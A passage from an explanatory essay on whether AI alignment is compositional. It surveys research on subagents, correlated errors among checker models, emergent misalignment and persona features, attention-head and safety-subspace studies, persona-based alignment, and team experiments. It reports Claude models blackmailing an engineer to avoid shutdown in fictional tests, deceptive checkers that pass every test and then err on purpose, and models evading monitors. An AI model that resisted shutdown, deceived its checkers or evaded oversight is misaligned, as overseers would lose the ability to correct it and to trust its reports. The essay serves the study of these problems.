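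It is also unclear which subagents to call unaligned. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes Maud, who sets her alarm for 6 a.m. at bedtime and keeps pressing snooze in the morning. Bedtime Maud and morning Maud are unsympathetic to each other, but not hostile. Whether morning Maud is the misaligned part depends on if "what Maud wants" means her plan the night before, her wish at 6 a.m. or some compromise.

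The parts may not be agents. Sotala notes that one can also see them as sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. In *Internal Alignment (Human)*, Raemon and plex (2021) similarly say that inner conflict might be either a struggle between subagents or one agent making complicated decisions.

In an online discussion of subagents, a researcher with about two decades of experience in computational cognitive neuroscience defended the single-agent view. The researcher argued that goals compete for attention, but making a complex plan takes the whole brain, so no goal can plan against the others on its own. Another participant thought that several drives influence a decision at once, some favoring sleep because tomorrow matters and others opposing it because it brings tomorrow closer. Even goals that take turns can interfere with each other. For example, one person trying to save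 money felt tempted to order a pizza quickly, before noticing that it would cost anything.

Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, also treats conflicting aims as normal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in certain contexts. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. *Shard theory is it true for humans* gives another of Pope and Turner's examples, in which a baby who likes juice gradually learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it and imagine where it might be.

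AI systems often learn by reinforcement too, so they might develop something similar. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope's interviewer presented the alternatives as ruthless, coherent optimization and a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values in the responses of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and studied how they varied by context. Shard theory would predict this sort of variation, but a single set of values applied to different situations could also produce it.

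If shard theory is right, the labels "aligned" and "unaligned" don't fit shards well unless the context is specified. The same liking for juice may lead a child to the fridge at home and to someone else's cup at a party. A good person needs shards that balance one another in the situations that arise. Removing Maud's desire for sleep, for example, would not improve her, because even a shard with a narrow aim may be essential to that balance.

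### Too many ways to divide an agent

A mathematical theory of subagents gives another reason for caution about labels. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes. It combines two subagents with equal weight by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

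Suppose the household robot does one of three things each evening. The table shows two pairs of subagents, each of which combines to give exactly this robot.

| | Tidies | Cooks | Breaks a plate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole robot | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| First pair: tidier | 79.4% | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| First pair: cook | 19.8% | 79.4% | 0.8% |
| Second pair: careful subagent | 49.995% | 49.995% | 0.01% |
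| Second pair: plate-breaker | 25% | 25% | 50% |

One description gives the robot two helpful subagents, and the other includes a subagent that breaks plates half the time. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model can be split into any number of different subagents, and that one can choose some of them in advance. So a description of a very well-behaved robot could include an arbitrarily destructive subagent.

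They also prove that a group can benefit an agent but not all of its subagents, if "benefit" means making the outcomes that an agent favours more likely in a certain sense. For example, a person may gain from joining a productive team while the part of them that wants to sleep loses. Some sets of agents can't be combined in a way that benefits them all, whatever weight each one gets.

They also prove that strengthening a friendly persona, which they call Luigi, gives more weight to an opposing persona, Waluigi, if the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was and the other friendly personas keep their weight. This is partly arithmetic, since something has to offset the stronger Luigi to keep the overall behaviour nearly the same.

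Lee and colleagues don't claim that these subagents correspond to identifiable circuits in a network. Without evidence from inside the robot, nobody could say whether the plate-breaker is a real part of the robot or just one way of describing it.

### Can messy parts be made safe?

Christiano and several MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, have long disagreed about "messy" AI, which comes from training or brute-force search and doesn't reason by principles that people understand. The MIRI researchers want to understand intelligence well enough to write down an idealized version of it. People could then explain why an AI took an action, much as they can follow a chess program that looks for the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best reply. Without such an explanation, the MIRI researchers see little reason to expect the AI to be aligned.

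Christiano would rather find ways to turn any AI capability into an equally powerful aligned one. Safety researchers are a small minority in the field, so they can't expect to invent better AI than everyone else. A safe system that performs much worse may also lose out to an unsafe one. If a messy system works well, he wants researchers either to build an aligned system that works for the same reason or to find a fundamental obstacle to doing so.

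Under a middle position, designers may use messy components if they severely restrict what those components can do. For example, the household robot could use a trained network that only reports the positions of mugs, and leave the planning to code that people understand. The network might make strange mistakes, but it would have little opportunity to pursue any goal. If Christiano is right that people can align messy AI in general, the restrictions are unnecessary.

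Jessica Taylor, who set out the dispute, was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. She thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI system is far easier than converting every kind of unaligned one. The researcher Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He expected aligned systems to be more complex than unaligned ones, and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure, with no single fundamental obstacle explaining the difference.

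The middle position is now hard to apply to the most capable systems, because developers use large trained networks for planning as well as perception. In a language-model agent, the trained network performs most of the reasoning, and only the scaffolding is easy to understand.

### Checkers that fail together

A whole can also be better than its parts if they correct one another's mistakes. Suppose three checkers each judge whether a plan is safe, each errs 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

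3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If the checkers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the cases in between. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

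chance that both err = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each err 10% of the time, the chance that both err is 1% + 9% × r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that, with one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual checkers mattered as well as their diversity.

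Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On one set of sentences, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a majority of independent judges with similar error rates. Even with more judges, the panel would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes if the average correlation stayed the same.

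Voting can produce worse answers than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better checkers may not be more independent.

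Checking the models two at a time can also miss the risk that they all fail together. Suppose three checkers each err half the time. On each plan, either exactly one of them errs or all three do, and these four possibilities are equally likely. Any two checkers look independent, but all three err together 25% of the time, twice as often as independent checkers would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar excess among 67 models. On 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. Varied groups of models still did better than uniform groups of the same quality.

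### Do alignment techniques share their failures?

The same arithmetic applies to the methods that developers use to align a system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to keep a system safe if it works. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

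To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. The conditions include very fast progress in AI capabilities, models that become deceptive early in training, collusion between AIs, and tasks for which checking an answer is no easier than producing one.

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers are all easy to add to current training, but they turned out to have nearly the same weaknesses. Training on human ratings may fail under five of the seven conditions, and the other two techniques may fail under those five and one more. Using all three would therefore add much less safety than using three techniques with different weaknesses.

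Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but might fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and edits directions in a model's activations. It doesn't depend on AIs checking one another, but an already deceptive model might evade it. Together, they cover almost every condition on the list. The main exception is that a model may learn the wrong lesson from alignment training and behave dangerously in new situations. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness. The seventh, Scientist AI, would avoid it by building a system that explains the world without pursuing goals, but that system would probably be much less capable than its competitors.

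Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgments are debatable. For example, they list Christiano's amplification method in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also didn't measure failure rates, and two techniques might share a weakness but still fail on different occasions.

### Random errors and errors with a purpose

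The 2.8% figure for three independent checkers applies only if all three are trying to do their job. If one is trying to get a particular harmful plan approved, and the other two are honest but each err 10% of the time, the majority approves the plan whenever either honest checker makes a mistake. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A single honest checker would approve the plan only 10% of the time, so the family would be safer with one honest checker and no vote. If two of the three are trying to get the plan approved, the majority always approves it.

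A component can also have an excellent record and still make errors on purpose. Imagine two checkers that each judge 1,000 plans and make one mistake. One of the plans would let a burglar in. If the first checker errs at random and the second works for the burglar, the chance of misjudging that plan is 0.1% for the first and 100% for the second, though both are 99.9% accurate. Garrabrant and Demski make this point about the "treacherous turn", when a deceptively aligned system stops pretending to be aligned. Machine learning usually aims for good average performance, but a treacherous turn is an error made where it will do the most damage.

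Tests are much better at catching a checker that makes random errors than one that has a different goal. A checker that errs at random 10% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tests without a mistake, whereas one with a different goal could pass any number of tests if it recognised them as tests.

Garrabrant and Demski illustrate how bad this can get with a program that should only ever print 1, where printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest possible wait for the first 0 grows faster with program length than any computable function. No procedure can therefore compute, for every program length, how many 1s an observer must see before trusting a program completely. The problem would be easy if people could read and understand the code, but what training produces is often difficult to analyse.

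## Have aligned or misaligned components been found inside trained models?

Trained networks are hard to analyse, but researchers can search them for parts that make a model behave well or badly. Several teams have found directions and attention heads that strongly affect how often a language model misbehaves. Other teams have found that safe, useful and harmful behaviour depend on much the same parts of a network, or that the direction linked to misbehaviour varies by subject.

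### How researchers test a component

The search usually starts with two sets of answers, one good and one bad. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations over each set of answers, then subtract the good average from the bad one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector, a direction linked to a character trait, as a difference of this kind.

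Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (2, 5) for kind answers and (6, 4) for cruel ones. The direction from kind to cruel would be (6 − 2, 4 − 5) = (4, −1). Adding half of this vector to the activations of a typical kind answer would give (4, 4.5), halfway to a typical cruel one. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of activations.

The direction might reflect some other difference between the two sets, such as length or tone, so researchers also alter the model's internal activity and check how its answers change. One method, called steering, adds or subtracts a multiple of the vector while the model writes. Another replaces the output of an attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier words to later ones, with the output of the same head in another version of the model. If the direction or head affects the model's behavior,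 the answers should get better or worse as predicted.

Any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour, so careful researchers also disturb random directions or heads for comparison. A disturbance can also stop a model from giving dangerous advice by making it write gibberish, so researchers have to check that its answers still make sense and that it can still do other tasks, such as arithmetic.

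A component that passes these tests can be given a contextual label for this model and prompts like the ones in the test, but not yet a context-free one. Cutting a lamp's cord puts out the light, but the cord doesn't contain light, and the same cord on a faulty heater could help start a fire. Other components may matter too. Even the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied contained several sub-networks that could each perform the whole task.

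### Bad advice and toxic personas

Much of the evidence for localized misalignment comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in many other areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

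*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, although a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

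They found it with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Perales Valdes and Garg used to redirect a robot. The autoencoder broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Six of the others relate to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

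Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

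Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

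These effects are strong, but they aren't evidence of a single misaligned part. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce falsehoods. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

Whether the feature counts as aligned or misaligned also depends on context. A model shouldn't advise a worried parent in the voice of a thug, but it may need the same feature to write a convincing thug for a crime writer or to screen messages for abuse.

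The broad misbehaviour was also partly separate from the narrow habit that caused it. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it for just 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the toxic character without fully correcting the coding habit.

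Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes similar patterns of activity for other character traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the vectors for "evil", flattery and making up facts each cause the corresponding behaviour, and that training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can all strengthen or weaken them. But persona vectors can be broken down into smaller parts. The parts of "evil" include features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, so anyone who wanted to label the smallest misaligned part would have to look below the level of the vector. They would eventually reach features, such as one for conspiracy theories, that are also useful for legitimate work such as history.

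### Five attention heads in three models

If misalignment were a distinct component, it should appear in the same place in models that became misaligned through different training. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models, and the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Interventions based on one model's direction could also suppress misbehaviour in another model.

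Similar directions might still come from different mechanisms. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these mechanisms in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction.

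Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads this way for each version and kept the top five. Three heads appeared in all three lists. Random lists would have had an average of 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001, heads in common.

The main test supported the opposite conclusion. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of its five selected heads with that of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

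| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads beat all ten random sets in every model, and the answers didn't become less coherent. The number of correct answers to 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one. Applying the medical replacement to a model trained on good medical advice hardly affected its preference for good answers over bad ones.

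The figures are rough because they come from only nine prompts, each with 16 answers. In the medical model, the advantage of the selected heads over random ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percentage points. That model still gave 33 misaligned answers out of 144, down from 56, and about a quarter of the misaligned answers remained in the other two models. If the five heads were a misaligned component, something else in the network was misaligned as well.

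The problem may originate in earlier layers rather than in the heads themselves. A head's output depends on everything that earlier layers have passed to it, so replacing the output also removes the effects of changes in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this and don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for bad answers over good ones. This suggests the heads are partly interchangeable between the models, which is more than most experiments on components have shown. But all three models started from the same network. There would be no reason to expect head 4 of layer 21 to have the same function in a model with a different design.

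### Directions that strengthen good and bad alike

Emergent misalignment involves a small amount of extra training, while the alignment training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant is much broader. Some developers have hoped that the effects of this broader training lie in a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that affects only safety. They could then protect those directions during later training, blocking harmful changes while allowing useful ones.

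Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this hope on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards, and used linear algebra to find the directions of greatest change. They then trained one copy of the model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each copy's weight change that lay along those directions.

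Keeping these directions, rather than random ones, similarly improved the effectiveness of both the mathematics training and the harmful training. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried filtering out harm from a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Training on the mixture raised one Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73%, but also raised its average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. With half of the directions filtered out, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, so the filter removed about three-fifths of the added harm but also two-thirds of the improvement in mathematics.

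Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the safety subspace was somewhere else by measuring how much the main directions of different kinds of training overlapped. Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so if a dedicated safety subspace existed, the main directions of both should overlap there. But the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training or, in models with separate safety training, between safety training and mathematics training.

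The activations didn't reveal a separate safety region either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those from a set of harmless mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. Their evidence counts against a clean division of the weights into safety and non-safety parts, at least in small models and along linear directions, though their methods could have missed a safety region.

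### Good habits in the wrong place

A direction can also be easy to find but have no fixed label as aligned or misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models only on good answers. One set consisted of advice to researchers to keep and share their data so that others could check their results. After this training, the models were more likely to recommend keeping or sharing mobile app users' private data.

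After the training, between 11.9% and 31.2% of the models' answers to privacy questions were misaligned, up from between 0.2% and 2.4%. Training on a second set of examples, about choosing farm animals by sex, raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. But no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the usual test for emergent misalignment, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

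Bakman and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction for each subject and found that steering a model along it produced more misaligned answers than steering along a random direction. By that standard, they had found a misaligned component. But unlike the directions Soligo and colleagues found, these were almost at right angles to one another, so the model had separate harmful tendencies in particular subjects rather than a single general direction for misalignment.

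They traced the problem to the way the models represent questions. In simplified form, a layer takes a list of numbers h that represents the question and multiplies it by a table of weights W, producing hW. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by:

h(W + ΔW) − hW = hΔW

Training therefore has nearly the same effect on two questions with nearly the same internal representation, h. The models represent "What should we do with this research data?" and "What should we do with this user data?" similarly, so training on one also affects the other. When Bakman and colleagues made the representations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most settings, though the models also learned their new task slightly less well.

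General safety training didn't reliably help. For privacy, even 4,000 general safety examples didn't offset 1,000 examples about research data, but 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to its original level. It is hard to know in advance which 50 examples a model will need.

The habit of recommending that people keep their data is neither aligned nor misaligned, because that advice is good for a laboratory but bad for an app that records where its users sleep.

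### A cleaner set of features

One could reply that Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the wrong units. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions, and a direction that matters for safety may also partly represent unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts so that each feature stands for one.

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a training method called SAILS on this idea. Their theorem covers the case where safety depends on *r* independent directions. Subtracting the average activations for safe answers from those for unsafe ones gives only one vector, which can't cover all *r* directions however much data researchers collect. The error is always √(r − 1), where 0 is a perfect match, so five directions give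 an error of 2. Selecting individual features from a sparse autoencoder can bring the error arbitrarily close to 0.

The theorem assumes that each concept has its own feature, with very little interference, and that concepts irrelevant to safety don't differ at all between safe and unsafe answers. Anyone who doubts that safety can be separated from other things will doubt these assumptions. The theorem is also a criticism of using a single average difference, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used many directions at once.

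SAILS finds features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, uses their directions as the starting point for a small set of extra weights, and then trains those weights on safe examples. With this method, Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, answered 99.6% of a set of hostile prompts safely, compared with 92.4% when the extra weights started at random. The SAILS version also scored higher on general ability (0.404 against 0.350).

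The method also gave some idea of which layers best distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. In a smaller Gemma model with 26 layers, safe and unsafe answers looked alike in the early layers and almost completely different in the later middle ones. When the method used four well-spaced layers, 96.8% of answers were safe, compared with 92.4% when it used all 26.

But directions that are a good starting point for training don't necessarily contain the model's safety. They shifted during training, and adding a penalty to keep the model's activations within them made the model slightly less safe (95.2%, down from 96.8%). Directly strengthening the safety features reduced toxic output by at most 32%. Automated descriptions of the features, such as "data privacy and user consent" and "legal considerations and regulations", also suggest that they represent subjects relevant to safety, which a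 lawyer helping a company avoid its obligations would need to understand too.

### Why the findings can all be true

The studies looked at different models, different behaviours and different kinds of part.

| Study | Models | Behaviour | Kind of part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, o3-mini | broad malice after narrow training | autoencoder features |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | broad malice after narrow training | attention heads |
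| Ponkshe and colleagues | five Llama and Qwen models | harmful answers and skill at mathematics | directions in weights and activations |
| Bakman and colleagues | four Llama and Qwen models | good advice in the wrong setting | directions in activations |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues (SAILS) | two Gemma models and one Llama | safe answers to harmful requests | autoencoder features |

A part can control a behaviour without being reserved for it, just as a car's steering wheel controls where the car goes but can't be removed without losing other abilities. Steering experiments show control, because turning a part up makes the model behave worse. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for exclusiveness, meaning a part that affects safety and nothing else. In Haseeb and Tahir's study, the 30 mathematics questions come closest to testing exclusiveness, but they say this test doesn't establish much.

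Finding what brief training has changed is also easier than finding everything that makes a model safe. OpenAI's team compared the same model before and after a short period of training on bad advice, already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and had prompts that brought it out. They describe this as a relatively straightforward case. Full alignment training simultaneously teaches a model to follow instructions, explain things clearly and refuse some requests, so the changes it makes inside the model are bound to be mixed.

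The disagreement over whether misalignment points in one direction probably has to do with the training data. One bad adviser might give reckless advice about medicine, money and sport, so a model can learn all three by becoming more like that adviser. Nobody behaved badly in Bakman and colleagues' data, so there was no bad character to learn. The misalignment arose because each habit spread too far, and a habit of sharing data has little in common with a habit of choosing by sex.

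Whether harmless and harmful prompts appear to overlap also depends on how the overlap is measured. Suppose a model represents harmless prompts as points from 1 to 3 on a line and harmful prompts as points from 7 to 9. A measure of which directions the prompts use would show complete overlap, because there is only one direction, but a feature that switches on above 5 would separate them perfectly. Sparse autoencoders have such thresholds, so they may separate prompts that use the same directions. This could explain how SAILS found a difference in activations where Ponkshe and colleagues found overlap, but it doesn't overturn their result about weights, which the SAILS experiments didn't test.

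I would expect the disagreement to narrow if someone ran both methods on the same models with a thorough test of general ability.

### Aligning a character

The word "persona" recurs in this research, and some researchers think the persona is what should be labeled aligned or misaligned. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author. While learning to predict text, the model learns to write as many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Chatbot users are mainly talking to this character.

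Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing goals to a language model, but not of ascribing them to a character in a story. On this view, asking whether a direction in the network is aligned is a bit like asking whether a paragraph of *Hamlet* is ambitious. The Assistant is a character who can be honest or spiteful, and the network contains whatever is needed to write its lines and those of every other character.

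On this account, emergent misalignment happens because training on an answer makes the model more inclined to portray the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious or careless in general. If the user in each training example asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer a sign of bad character, and training on it doesn't make the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

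On this account, directions can still select the character. Christina Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction with helpful, professional characters near one end. The axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant, and emotional conversations can make a model drift along it, away from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suspect, though, that the parts of a network formed in early training may be easier to interpret than those formed later. If so, researchers will tend to find evidence for personas, which come from early training, more easily than evidence for anything learned later.

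An aligned Assistant makes the whole system aligned only if nothing else in the system has aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether anything else does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that selects which character the network plays.

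If that last possibility is right, checking characters one by one could miss a problem. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to keep people talking. The mechanism might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a more absorbing character. The chatbot as a whole would then seek people's attention, even if none of its characters did and each one passed an inspection.

Marks and colleagues find the evidence inconclusive. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file, with no sign of an alien aim. In a less reassuring experiment, the Assistant's preferences somehow affected words the model wrote for the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes, and had the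 model finish the user's sentence. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before assistant training, the model typically treated the two results as about equally likely.

The story itself could also go wrong. An author can write about a decent character who slowly becomes corrupt but doesn't plan or foresee it. If the Assistant were such a character, checking its present values would reveal no problem. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a forum post from March 2026, applies the same uncertainty to three popular alignment techniques, because what each one achieves depends on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains, which nobody knows.

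### How far alignment training carries over

If alignment belongs to a character, training that improves the character should improve its conduct in situations the training never covered. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this behavior, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

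Training the model on around 10,000 answers to similar tests, all showing the AI behaving well, reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in these answers also explained its values and its reasons for acting well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A different set of examples worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, but the AI itself faces no temptation and never has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude didn't rewrite its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

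The two approaches differed more on new tests. Training on situations like the original test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit, while training on the advice examples gave the best overall result on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider the first approach risky because it makes a model look better on the test without making it much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the original test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

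In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved blackmail. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is what one would hope to see if the training had changed the model's character and not just a set of responses.

But the model wasn't always playing that character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. So even a character's label may depend on context, since "Claude behaves well" describes the network only while it is playing Claude. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out situations in which the network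 would still do serious harm.

Jack Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about the general pattern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that much of what they tried didn't carry over.

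For years, the team's main aim was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact. Sorting a network's parts into aligned and unaligned would require a full account of this kind, which has proved difficult to produce. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

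The change is partly due to urgency, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and people who read only the output may miss it. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read the activations and look for misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. The monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence, but they don't depend on a complete list of parts. A monitor that detects Claude planning to hide a mistake is useful even if nobody can identify which of the heads and features involved were misaligned.

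## Do individually aligned models stay aligned as a group?

An attention head does nothing outside its network, so researchers can't see how it behaves alone. With a whole model, they can give the same task to one copy and to a team of copies, then compare the results. If alignment were compositional, a team of aligned copies would be aligned too. In several experiments from 2026, teams behaved much worse than single copies of the same model. But this counts against compositionality only if the copies were aligned, and hadn't merely passed tests run on one copy at a time.

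### Teams that share a goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

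No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget and would miss half the cases, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

In one version of the experiment, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, who couldn't message the others. With all five models, the single agent's programs caught more cases. The gap was about 1 percentage point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1, but nearly 60 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five.

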